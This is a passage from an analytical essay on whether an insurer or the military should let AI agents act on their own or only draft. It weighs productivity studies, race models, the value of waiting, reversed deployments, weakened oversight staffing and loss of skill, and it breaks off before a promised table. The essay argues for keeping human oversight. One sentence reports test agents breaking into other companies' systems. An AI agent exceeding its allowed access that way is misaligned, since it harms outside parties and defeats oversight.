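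The Army's claims have the same weakness. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's task force on generative AI, said that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cybersecurity job from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Another reduced the time for an incident report from 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both figures may well be true, but they are single examples chosen by the person in charge, and no one has reported the jobs on which agents saved no time.

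### How quickly the results date

Alibaba ran its trial in early 2024, and Ju and Aral ran theirs that October with a model that is now more than two years old. Merali estimated that each year of model progress cut the time people needed for a task by 8%. At that rate, a task that took 25 minutes with a two-year-old chatbot would now take about 21, which would make old drafting results somewhat out of date but not useless.

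Results for acting agents probably go out of date much faster. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task an agent can complete half the time doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it grows roughly elevenfold in two years. An agent from 2025 that needed constant debugging is therefore a poor guide to what the insurer could buy today, and the 17.7% slowdown may have disappeared or reversed. Because agents are improving faster at acting than at drafting, older studies are likely to understate how much output a drafting-only rule loses now.

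The people checking the work don't get faster every seven months, though. Merali found that newer models produced better work on their own, but that people using them produced work of about the same quality whichever model they had. The participants seem to have stopped once the result was good enough. If handlers do the same, a better model will save the insurer time but won't improve its letters unless the insurer changes what it asks of its handlers.

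The newest evidence, from Perplexity and GitHub, covers the first months of 2026, and neither study was randomised. *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, a trial registered by Bojinov (2026), should help because it planned to randomly assign about 2,000 employees of a large company to different kinds of AI, including agents built with local knowledge, one central agent and the standard Microsoft Copilot. The registry entry gives no results. The trial also compares ways of building agents, while an insurer needs a comparison of the same agent with and without permission to act.

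### From saved minutes to profit

Time that workers save doesn't automatically benefit their employer. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. The figure doesn't show how large the effects were, so companies that already benefited may have benefited more. Still, most companies reported no effect, even though their staff were saving a good deal of time. Rogelberg cites analysts who estimated that workers who use AI save up to an hour a day, but that productivity had risen modestly or not at all because too few companies had adopted it.

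Low adoption can't be the whole explanation, because saved time also fails to show up in the accounts of companies that do use AI. If drafts save a handler 16 minutes on a claim and the handler spends them answering other emails more carefully, customers benefit but the insurer's accounts don't change. A software company can try to sell more software, but an insurer's workload depends on events such as burst pipes, so saved time becomes profit only if the insurer employs fewer handlers or takes on more customers without hiring.

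The insurer can use this to price the drafting-only rule. Suppose a handler costs £40,000 a year and the insurer processes 100,000 claims a year. The 24 extra handlers in the first example cost £960,000, or £9.60 per claim. If a serious error costs £2,000, as in the earlier example of delays, an acting agent would be cheaper if it caused fewer than about one extra serious error per 200 claims. Attacks could sharply raise the cost of errors, so the insurer would have to add an allowance for them.

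If the drafting agent also fills in the forms and a handler releases them, the rule requires only three extra handlers, at a cost of £1.20 per claim. Letting the agent act is then worthwhile only if it causes fewer than one extra error in about 1,700 claims. The insurer can find out which case applies by timing each step of a few dozen claims before it debates permissions.

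## Whether rivals gain when one organisation holds back

An insurer that limits its AI agents to drafting has to pay for extra claims handlers, a cost it can estimate by measuring how long its claims take to process. It may also lose customers to a rival whose agents settle claims in minutes, and that loss depends on what other companies do. It matters how much business the insurer loses, where that business goes, and who pays for any accidents the agents cause.

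### Two insurers

Suppose two similar insurers each choose between agents that act and agents that only draft. All figures are invented and in millions of dollars a year. Acting agents bring in 1.0 but cause accidents that cost 0.8 on average, which leaves 0.2. Drafting agents bring in 0.4 after the cost of their own errors. An insurer that uses drafting agents while its rival uses acting agents loses business worth 0.3, which leaves it 0.1.

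| What they do | Lost business disappears | Lost business goes to the rival | It goes to the rival, and customers bear half the accident losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both draft | 0.4 each | 0.4 each | 0.4 each |
| One acts, one drafts | Acting 0.2, drafting 0.1 | Acting 0.5, drafting 0.1 | Acting 0.9, drafting 0.1, customers lose 0.4 |
| Both act | 0.2 each | 0.2 each | 0.6 each, customers lose 0.8 |

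Business disappears if, for example, the customers who leave give up their cover altogether. An insurer then earns 0.4 by drafting and 0.2 by acting if its rival drafts, and 0.1 by drafting and 0.2 by acting if its rival acts. Each insurer does best by copying the other, so the outcome is stable whether both draft or both act. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side's choice depends on how sure it is of the other. If an insurer thinks its rival will act with probability *p*, it can expect to earn 0.4 − 0.3*p* from drafting, which is more than the 0.2 from acting as long as *p* is below two-thirds. A believable promise from the rival to draft could therefore keep both drafting.

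If the customers instead go to the insurer that deploys alone, that insurer earns 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Each insurer then earns more by deploying now, whatever its rival does. It earns 0.5 rather than 0.4 if the rival holds back, and 0.2 rather than 0.1 if the rival deploys. Both therefore deploy, and each earns 0.2 instead of the 0.4 it would have earned if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't solve it, because an insurer that believed its rival's promise would still earn more by breaking its own.

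Suppose customers bear half the accident losses, perhaps because nobody compensates them for wrongly refused claims. Each insurer then pays only 0.4 for accidents and keeps 0.6 from acting. If both act, each earns 0.2 more than if both had drafted. Their customers lose 0.8, twice the insurers' combined gain. An insurer with no competitors would also choose to act, since 0.6 is more than 0.4, so competition does not explain the choice.

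The dilemma also depends on the numbers. An insurer should draft regardless of what its rival does if drafting loses it less than 0.2 of business, or if drafting brings in more than 0.5. Drafting might bring in that much if the agent also fills in the payment forms and a handler only releases them. At 0.6, drafting beats acting by 0.6 to 0.5 against a rival that drafts, and by 0.3 to 0.2 against one that acts. If better controls cut the accident losses below 0.6, both insurers are better off acting and there is no dilemma.

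### Models of competing firms

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a prisoner's dilemma in which the damage comes from layoffs instead of accidents. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving. The worker then spends less, but that loss is spread over every firm in the sector, so with ten equal firms each bears only a tenth of it. Every firm therefore automates more than is best for the group, even if they all foresee the result. More competitors make this worse, while a monopolist would bear the whole loss and so would not over-automate. Better AI doesn't help, because each firm tries to gain market share by automating more than its rivals, and these gains cancel out when they all do it.

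In the paper's illustrative case, firms in a very competitive market automate at twice the rate that would maximise their joint profits, assuming that workers spend half their income on the sector's own product. That assumption might be reasonable for a very broad sector, but not for insurance. If workers spent 2% of their income on it, the same formulas would give about 2% too much automation instead of 100%. The mechanism is sound, but an insurer deciding whether to let its agent pay claims can ignore this effect.

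*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that competition can make firms more careful. In the paper's model, one AI company supplies several competing firms, which pay for their own accidents and can each spend money to make the AI safer for their own use. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. Competition therefore generally leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier, however, may spend too little, because its fees don't capture the full benefit of safer AI.

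These results don't contradict each other. The firms in Tsoy's model already use AI and are choosing how safe to make it, so the model doesn't show that competition would stop an insurer from deploying too early. It also excludes catastrophic risks. Its mechanism still matters for the insurers, because if a careless agent's mistakes raise its owner's costs, some business will move to the more careful insurer, and the 0.3 will be smaller or may even become negative.

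Whether rivals gain when one insurer holds back depends on whether careless insurers pay for their mistakes. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model how much a firm spends on checking its agents' work. In their model, the more a firm has to pay for failures it didn't catch, the more it checks. If it pays nothing, its spending on checks falls to the minimum feasible level, and it deploys agents nobody is monitoring. Customers can't be relied on to punish this. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews research on product safety and concludes that firms tend to take less care when their customers can see less of it. Policyholders see the price every year but find out how an insurer settles claims only when they make one.

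*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents the most pessimistic model, which describes the race to build artificial general intelligence. In it, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would hit all the players, whoever caused it. Firms deploy as fast as they can even if they expect to lose by doing so, and they don't slow down when the potential catastrophe is worse. The results apply to any race in which a catastrophe would be shared and little is left for latecomers. Claims handling meets neither condition, because an insurer that doesn't deploy an agent mostly avoids the accidents its rival's agent causes, and an insurer that automates second still has plenty of customers to serve.

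### The value of waiting

The two-insurer example treats accident losses as a known average. In practice, an insurer doesn't know how dangerous its agent is, but it may find out. Suppose the 0.8 reflects a 40% chance that acting agents cause losses of 2.0 a year and a 60% chance that they cause none. An insurer that acts then earns either −1.0 or 1.0. Leaving the rival aside, its expected earnings over two years are:

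| Policy and circumstances | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, and learn the truth without acting | 0.40 | 0.76 | 1.16 |
| Draft, and learn nothing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Act, with the option of returning to drafts | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Act, with no way back | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The 0.76 is the expected payoff for an insurer that learns whether the agents are safe before deciding how to use them. It has a 60% chance of earning 1.0 from safe agents and a 40% chance of earning 0.4 by staying with drafts.

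Waiting is therefore best if tests or other companies' experience will reveal the danger within a year. If only the insurer's own use can reveal it, and the insurer can go back, acting at once is better, by 0.96 to 0.80, even though drafting looks better than acting in year 1. If the insurer cannot go back, acting is the worst policy whether or not the truth would have come out.

If a rival acts immediately and takes business worth 0.3 in the first year, the value of waiting falls from 1.16 to 0.86. With these numbers, competition is a reason to hurry only if the insurer can undo the results, in which case acting now is worth 0.96. If it can't, acting now is worth 0.40, less than half the value of waiting.

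Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study the same choice for a whole economy. A new technology grows faster than the old one and can spread to every sector, but it may prove disastrous. Their main assumptions are that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, that some sectors won't be able to switch back, and that society becomes more confident with each year without a disaster. They conclude that adoption should be gradual, usually slow at first and faster once a disaster looks unlikely. If the possible damage is large, a faster-growing technology should eventually spread more slowly, because the damage would grow faster too.

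In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and any disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology couldn't switch back, and the damage is between one and five times what a sector produces with it. The old technology grows by 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new one grows by 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

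These figures are not forecasts, and they depend heavily on the inputs. A year without a disaster lowers the estimated risk only from 20% to about 19.2%, so society learns very slowly. The example also discounts future losses at 4% a year. Lasting damage that starts at $1 a year has a present value of $500 if it grows at 3.8% a year, but only about $71 if it grows at 2.6%. A claims department can learn much faster than society does in this example, and most of its mistakes don't cause damage that keeps growing.

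Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too quickly, even without a race. In their model, each sector has one representative firm with no direct competitor. The firm adopts too soon because it counts only its own share of the damage, like the insurers whose customers bear half the accident losses.

Their most disputable assumption is that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing. Gans's model has two periods. Under learning by doing, if the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible uses that society has adopted. If society can reverse adoption, learning by doing is a reason to speed up, even for a somewhat pessimistic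 planner. If it can't, an optimistic planner should slow down, while a pessimistic one may still want to adopt a little to learn. With lab learning, the prospect of learning never justifies going faster.

Gans's assumption makes small trials nearly useless. If the insurer let its agent act on a tenth of claims, a year's trial would have only a 10% chance of exposing a dangerous agent. A clean year would lower the estimated danger from 40% to 37.5%, and drafting would still be better. But ordinary errors are easier to find. An agent that gets one payment in 100 wrong will probably make a mistake within a few hundred payments, whether those are a tenth of the insurer's business or all of it. Attacks fit Gans's assumption better, since criminals may not bother with an agent until it controls enough money. The insurer can therefore learn about errors from a small trial, but it needs to hire testers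 to learn about attacks.

Regulators could combine the two kinds of learning. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator either permit immediate release or require a sandbox trial and use its results to decide on release or withdrawal.

A firm acting alone may gain more from a pilot than from immediate deployment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares deploying now, running a pilot and waiting. Deploying earns money immediately but ties the firm to a system that may benefit from only part of the next improvement in AI. A pilot earns nothing at first but builds skills the firm can use later. In one illustrative case, if the installed system captures 20% of the improvement, deployment is worth −0.098, a pilot 0.117 and waiting 0.014. If the system captures 80%, because the firm can easily swap in a new model, deployment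 is worth 0.358 and is the best option.

Tewari works for an investment firm that specialises in AI, and the numbers are not estimates from real companies. Competition appears only as a cost of delay, which in this case would have to exceed 0.215 before deployment did better than the pilot. For the insurer, a drafting agent should do better than Tewari's pilot, because it saves money while handlers learn which claims confuse it and which records it needs. But handlers who only get quicker at sending letters won't have learned how to run an agent that pays claims, so the insurer needs to use that time to prepare.

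An organisation that holds back can also learn from its rival. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) cites Hoppe's 2000 finding that uncertainty about a new technology can turn a race into a waiting game, because whoever moves second can see how the first mover fared. Agents' failures are sometimes public. After OpenAI's test agents broke into other companies' systems, US banks that had not been affected tightened their own controls. But an insurer whose agent quietly underpays customers won't publicise the error, so rivals learn less from common failures like this than from spectacular ones.

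### How early adopters have fared

Researchers can't use these models to measure how much business a cautious firm loses. They would have to compare firms whose agents act with similar firms whose agents only draft. The available studies compare early and late adopters of AI in general, which is a much less direct test.

Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used an AI model to score large American companies' AI adoption from their 2016 to 2025 annual reports, on a scale from 1 (no current use) to 5 (deep integration). Outside the technology sector, companies' profit margins were two to three percentage points lower in the early stages of adoption than they had been with no AI, but 12.6 points higher at level 5. This is the "J-curve" that economists often expect from a new technology, with costs coming before benefits.

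Yu and colleagues warn that successful companies may simply be able to afford more AI, so the figure of 12.6 points does not show that a cautious insurer would fall behind. Only 19 companies outside the technology sector had reached level 5. Yu and colleagues also found no significant link between adoption and revenue per employee, where an advantage from faster work ought to appear. When they compared companies within the same sector and year, the early dip was no longer statistically significant, although the gain at level 5 remained.

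Their figures for insurers are more useful for judging the competitive pressure on the claims department. In 2025, no insurer in the index had reached level 5, and 8.7% were at level 4, using AI in production and expecting a financial return. Another 61% were at level 3, where AI is part of some products or processes but the company doesn't yet emphasise financial results. The scores don't show whether insurers use AI to draft or to act, and some companies may have moved up since. Even so, an insurer that was still experimenting in 2025 was not unusual.

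Research on an older kind of AI provides better evidence on what happens over time. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Adopters became less productive at first. They accumulated unfinished goods, bought robots and shed workers as they reorganised production. Early adopters that got through the initial losses later grew faster on average. MIT Sloan reports that the losses were larger in older, more established companies, which suggests that an insurer with decades-old claims software could also face larger losses.

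The best evidence for moving early comes from a comparison of tens of thousands of companies. But it applies to companies that got through the losses, and a company deciding today doesn't know if it will. Factories also had to rebuild physical processes around AI, so a late starter couldn't catch up just by buying the same software. An office can change its agent's permissions much faster than a factory can rebuild those processes.

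Other evidence favours adopting later. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) compares companies that hired AI specialists in 2016 or 2017 with those that did not. As AI became more suitable for a company's field, the later adopters' AI skills brought higher productivity, but the early adopters had no significant gain of this kind. The early adopters had apparently built their skills around technology that wasn't ready. Companies choose when to hire, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result fits Tewari's warning about systems that can't benefit from later improvements.

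Surveys suggest that fear of rivals has grown faster than rivals' gains. Kreacic and Romeo (2025) report that half of the surveyed companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange worried that they were moving too slowly and could be left behind. Among companies with revenues of at least $1 billion, 17% reported savings or extra revenue of 10% or more from AI. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, over 90% said AI had not measurably changed their headcount in the past three years (AI News, 2026). According to the Belfer Center, most respondents to a November 2025 McKinsey survey who saw an effect on operating profit from AI put it at less than 5%.

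The consultancy BCG finds that, after adjusting for industry, revenue per employee is growing four percentage points faster at companies ahead in AI than at those behind. If that gap lasted five years, the leaders would be roughly a fifth more productive. But BCG sells advice on adopting AI, its comparison doesn't show that AI caused the gap, and Yu and colleagues found no such link. Both studies may be partly right if a few exceptional companies account for most of the gap.

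A firm that holds back sometimes gains from another firm's agent. In the negotiation experiment *Choose Your Agent* (2026), some participants let an AI delegate negotiate for them, while others in the same games negotiated themselves. The delegates improved the result for the group, and people who hadn't used one got much of the benefit. They earned slightly more on average than those who had, 0.218 compared with 0.201. An insurer that doesn't let its own agent act might similarly benefit if its suppliers' agents answered its questions faster, though results from a negotiation game may not carry over to an insurance market.

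### Deployments that companies reversed

An organisation that moves first may also have to undo the change later. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. In May 2025, its chief executive said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company started recruiting people again. The same year, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. It then found that it still needed the staff, reversed the decision and apologised.

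Neither reversal was a disaster, and Klarna kept its assistant for much of the work. Supporters of fast deployment can cite this as proof that companies can try agents and correct their mistakes. That seems fair for customer service, where a bad answer usually leads to another call and there are plenty of people with the right experience to hire. It is less reassuring for claims that handlers need years of experience to judge. Rivals that moved second also had an advantage, because they could learn from Klarna's mistake without making it themselves.

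Two well-known cases can't show how often deployments fail. Companies tend to announce new agents and quietly switch off those that don't work, so the public record probably makes early adoption look better than it is. But a cancelled pilot isn't necessarily a failure. An insurer that learns from a three-month pilot that its agent can't read plumbers' invoices has avoided a larger mistake.

### Where a lead lasts

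An early start gives a lasting advantage if it produces something that rivals can't buy later. Tewari lists access to customers, rights to data, influence over standards and scarce expertise among the things an organisation can lose by delaying. In a marketplace, for example, each buyer attracts sellers and each seller attracts buyers, so a late entrant may never catch up. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that an AI developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors, and faster AI research can speed up the next round of research.

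An insurer that buys its model from one of a few suppliers is in a weaker position to build a lead, because its competitors can buy the same model, or a better one, a few months later. But access to a model isn't enough if a company doesn't know where to use AI, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard.

That knowledge could give an insurer a lead, but an insurer that uses agents only for drafts can acquire much of it by having handlers mark the claims they would have trusted an agent to pay. Catalini and colleagues expect competitive advantage to move towards companies that can check agents' work and vouch for it. If they are right, an insurer would benefit from keeping good handlers while it waits.

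How long lost customers stay away matters more than how many leave at first. The insurer discussed earlier could either act at once, with the option of going back, or wait a year to learn whether agents are dangerous while its rival acts. Over five years, acting at once is worth 3.24. Waiting is worth 3.14 if the lost business comes back after the first year, but only 1.94 if the insurer goes on losing 0.3 every year. The harm from the same delay can therefore range from almost none to severe, depending on the market.

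Most household policies come up for renewal once a year, so an insurer can compete for lost customers fairly soon. Before deciding whether to let agents act on claims, it can ask departing customers why they left and count how many mention slow claims. If most say the premium was too high, settling claims faster won't keep them, and the insurer should ask whether letting agents act would allow it to charge less.

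### How long armed forces take to absorb AI

An article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, suggests that an enemy would gain less from a month's delay than the Pentagon's race argument assumes. By some assessments, China's openly available AI models trail the best American ones by three to seven months. The article calls this lead almost meaningless militarily, because armed forces take years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage.

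The article gives no measurement to support "years", but it lists familiar obstacles. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official now at the security company Binary Defense, names the need for clean data, secure systems, clear authority, human accountability and connections to old equipment. Project Maven was still developing nine years after it began, whereas GenAI.mil spread within months, because opening a chat window is much easier than connecting a model to a command system.

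If absorbing AI takes four years, six months of testing is a small part of the work. But a force that starts everything six months late will probably finish six months late, so slow absorption is a reason to begin early. The military can clean data, secure networks and decide who may approve what while it tests the agents, because none of this requires an agent to act. The tests will then delay deployment only if they finish last.

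Estes draws a different conclusion from the same obstacles. He argues that once models are good enough, the advantage passes to whoever deploys faster, has better operational data and is more willing to use AI in real work. The war in Ukraine gives this some support, since forces there have adapted AI-guided drones during the fighting. An army under attack learns quickly because it sees the results every day and can't postpone the decision. Learning this way is harder in peacetime, when nobody can be sure they have drawn the right lesson from deploying faster.

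Combat also fits the prisoner's dilemma better than insurance does, because ground that one side loses goes to the other. If agents really do decide battles, holding back puts a side at a serious disadvantage. This reasoning doesn't apply to everything an army does, since an enemy gains almost nothing if the personnel office takes longer to test its agents.

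## What each option does to an institution's ability to oversee agents

Supporters of restraint and supporters of speed each say their own policy builds an institution's capacity to supervise agents and to work without them.

Under a drafting-only rule, handlers still send every letter, which gives the insurer time to hire someone to test the agent, set up logs, and write and rehearse procedures for stopping it. Handlers also stay familiar with claims, provided they read what they send. But managers can waste that time, and staff don't learn how to supervise an agent that makes payments by watching one that only drafts. Staff under pressure may also turn to tools that the insurer never approved.

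If an insurer deploys an agent at full speed, staff start learning about payments in the first week. But the number of payments can grow faster than the number of people checking them, and handlers who no longer assess claims may forget how. If the insurer also cuts their jobs, switching the agent off can soon cost more than tolerating its mistakes.

### Time the Pentagon didn't use

The Pentagon had several years to build up its oversight of AI before Hegseth told it to hurry in January 2026. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed that work in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. According to the report, the department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and drew up a plan of 64 tasks in 2022 to put them into practice. Oliverio reported that 29 of the tasks were still unfinished by April 2026. The responsible-AI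 division had filled only three of its ten posts, and officials told GAO that it was unlikely to recruit more people during a reorganisation.

The division also ran a council where parts of the department could compare problems. The council stopped meeting in late 2024 and didn't resume until August 2025, because the division was busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials in four parts of the department said that in the meantime they had run into difficulties that more collaboration could have eased.

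Most of this happened before the order to speed up. The Pentagon had the time that advocates of restraint ask for in those years, though it wasn't following a drafting-only rule, and it left nearly half of its own plan undone. It had also been slow to identify its AI staff. In December 2023, GAO recommended that it put someone in charge of doing so and set a deadline. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* lists that recommendation as still open almost three years later.

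The Pentagon's oversight involves more than these three people. The armed services and defence agencies carry out most of the plan, with their own responsible-AI leads, so the auditors also surveyed officials working on ten AI projects. Most had taken at least first steps towards following the department's guidelines. But KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten didn't know if anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines, which are set out in a non-binding memo.

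Ten projects are too few to show how common these gaps are, since the Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI in February, and some of the ten were at an early stage. KJZZ also reports that the Pentagon had not carried out the auditors' two recommendations by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because developers who don't know who will monitor their system are unlikely to have designed it with that person in mind.

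### Tools that nobody approved

A restriction can also lead employees to use AI without the institution's knowledge. Suppose a claims handler at an insurer has a backlog, opens the claims system in a browser, and lets an agent on a personal account send the letters. The agent works under the handler's name and password, so its activity in the insurer's logs looks like that of an unusually productive employee. The agent has no limits or supervision, and managers don't know to impose any because they believe the restriction is being followed.

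This is a good argument against a total ban on AI but a weaker one against a drafting-only rule, because many people who turn to an outside chatbot probably want help with writing, which the approved agent already gives them. Unapproved use is hard to measure reliably, since surveys depend on people admitting that they broke a rule and company logs don't cover personal phones. To show that a ban causes unapproved use, researchers would also have to measure the same workforce before and after it, because some staff use their own tools even where no ban exists.

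Organisations can lose track even of AI they have approved. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), an audit of the US tax agency, the IRS, found that the agency's list of its AI uses omitted several tools that help investigators build criminal cases. A project to detect possible insider threats began in November 2022 but didn't appear on the list until June 2025. More than a quarter of the entries didn't explain how the AI was supposed to benefit the agency. An organisation that takes this long to list its own project is unlikely to notice one that an employee is hiding.

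The insurer could block agents it doesn't recognise from the claims system and ask handlers every few months which tools they use, without penalising them for their answers. The answers would also show where the approved agent is too limited. If half the handlers have found a way to automate the same form, the insurer should test automating that form first when it considers widening the agent's permissions.

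### Lessons that stay with one team

Supporters of speed argue that organisations learn by using agents, and Project Maven partly supports this. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases by four federal bodies. The Pentagon had funded Maven without clear written requirements because it wanted the technology quickly. Officials then found they couldn't hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries because the contracts didn't say what the suppliers owed. They have been adding performance requirements to later contracts. They also learned to give several suppliers small contracts and test their products before buying more.

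But none of the four bodies systematically recorded lessons like these, because their policies didn't require it. The Department of Veterans Affairs paid for a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. It dropped the tool in January 2023 because the improvement over existing methods didn't justify the cost. Staff didn't document what they learned, even though the department was buying other AI for suicide prevention.

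Staff at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, found that a model for assessing damage from aerial images had trouble telling types of homes apart. They told the supplier but kept no record, and FEMA used that supplier for another year. Other FEMA staff using the same contract could easily have relied on the model without knowing about the problem. Officials at every agency in the study said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI.

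The 13 purchases aren't a representative sample, and most weren't agents, but they reveal a gap in the argument for learning by doing. The people who use a system learn from it, but their employer learns only if someone writes the lesson down and someone else reads it. Otherwise the knowledge is lost when those people leave. An insurer that deploys at full speed to gain experience should therefore log each serious error, how staff noticed it and what they changed, and require the next team to read the log before it gets its own agent.

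### Fewer people to check more systems

The Pentagon office that independently tests new weapons shows how quickly an institution can lose expertise. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows a partial recovery to 45 posts by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or been cancelled, but the office still went from about two programmes per post to nearly four.

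Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, or programmes in fields they didn't know, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. In February 2026, the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects on a fast-track route for new weapons. Military Times reports that the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to expand oversight of that route.

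The auditors found a higher risk of weapons reaching troops with hidden faults, but no case where this had happened. That is only mildly reassuring, because an office with fewer testers will also find fewer faults. Most of these weapons aren't AI agents, but the armed forces would need the same kind of independent tester before they trusted an agent in combat, and they can't quickly replace people who understand electronic warfare.

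The IRS cut its AI staff while it planned to rely more on AI. FedScoop's *IRS cuts may mean agency’s ‘AI efforts will not succeed,’ GAO says* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would help offset the agency's job losses. By then, half of the technology chief's AI team had left, and the team had paused or suspended support for 10 of its 11 AI projects. The research unit lost 63 people who had worked on AI at least part-time.

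The agency's list of AI uses grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. The actual increase was closer to threefold, because the agency had started about 42 of the 126 before mid-2022 but hadn't listed most of them. That is still a lot for a shrinking staff to supervise, and GAO found that the agency had no plan for filling the gaps in their skills.

Cutting the people around an AI system can also make the system worse. One IRS official told the auditors that the agency might shelve a model that selects tax returns for audit, because it might have nobody left to do the audits. Others pointed out that fewer audits produce less data for training such models. The insurer would have the same problem, because it tests its agent against its handlers' decisions. If the handlers stop making decisions, the insurer will gradually lose the ability to tell whether a new version is any good.

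### What surveys say about readiness

Surveys suggest that many companies lack adequate controls for agents, but the firms that pay for these surveys sell software that would provide them. In March 2026, the Ponemon Institute published a survey of 1,878 IT and security staff, sponsored by the software company OpenText. Security Management's *From Data Theft to Security Control Doubts* reports that 43% said their organisation lacked proper controls for managing agents. It presents the same 43% response as the most common reason for not adopting agents, and only 38% of respondents worked for organisations that had adopted them even partly. Many of the organisations without controls may therefore be waiting to adopt agents, as the security agencies advise.

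The gap between managers and staff is harder to dismiss. Among top executives, 65% said their organisation had tools or processes for responding to misuse such as prompt injection, compared with 35% of staff and technicians. The executives may be wrong, or the tools may exist without staff having been told. Either way, staff would probably struggle to respond to an incident overnight. The executives are also the people most likely to decide how much an agent may do.

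ServiceNow, which sells software for running agents, surveyed 285 IT executives in 19 countries, and one of its vice presidents reported the results in FedScoop's *AI agents are ready to act. Is government ready to let them?* More than nine in ten respondents were piloting or implementing agents, but only 5% had redesigned jobs, workflows and controls for agents that act by themselves. That gap is less alarming than it sounds, because a company running a small pilot has no reason to redesign everyone's job. It would be more useful to survey only companies whose agents already act by themselves, and to ask when they last switched one off to see what happened.

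### Whether people lose the skill

The best-known evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 Polish study of colonoscopies done without the software, before and after doctors began using it routinely. The share in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This comparison can't establish that the software caused the drop, since the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

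A later trial in Norway tested the same idea more directly. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

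| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with up to 1,000 earlier examinations | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had help. After the help ended, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The apparent gain from 31.9% to 36.3% disappears once the analysis allows for differences between doctors, because those who had found the most polyps from the beginning did a larger share of the final examinations.

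The Norwegian result makes a loss as big as the Polish one less likely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The odds of a find are the share of examinations with a find divided by the share without one. In Poland, the odds fell to 0.73 of their previous level. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, they fell to 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The lower end of that interval would mean a drop from 28% to about 23%. The studies also counted different things, adenomas in one and polyps above a certain size in the other.

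Trainees may even benefit from computer-aided detection software. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had trained with it to doctors who had trained conventionally, and concluded that it improved their later work. But they used existing records and studied only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for the difference.

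This evidence doesn't settle what would happen to claims handlers. The Norwegian doctors did an average of about 134 examinations each with the software, and a handler who checks 20 claims a day would pass that number in a week and a half at most. The doctors also still did the whole examination themselves while the software pointed things out on the screen. An agent allowed to act handles the whole claim, so the handler gets no practice unless the insurer provides it. Skills could therefore fade faster than in either study, and new handlers might never acquire them. Under a drafting-only rule, a handler who spends ten minutes on each draft still gets some practice, but one who spends a minute probably gets very little.

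### Working without the agent

To be able to switch its agent off, the insurer needs trained people, a manual procedure and regular drills. The table shows what happens if the agent is off for five working days, using the earlier example of 400 claims a day, 60 minutes per claim by hand and 400 working minutes per handler.

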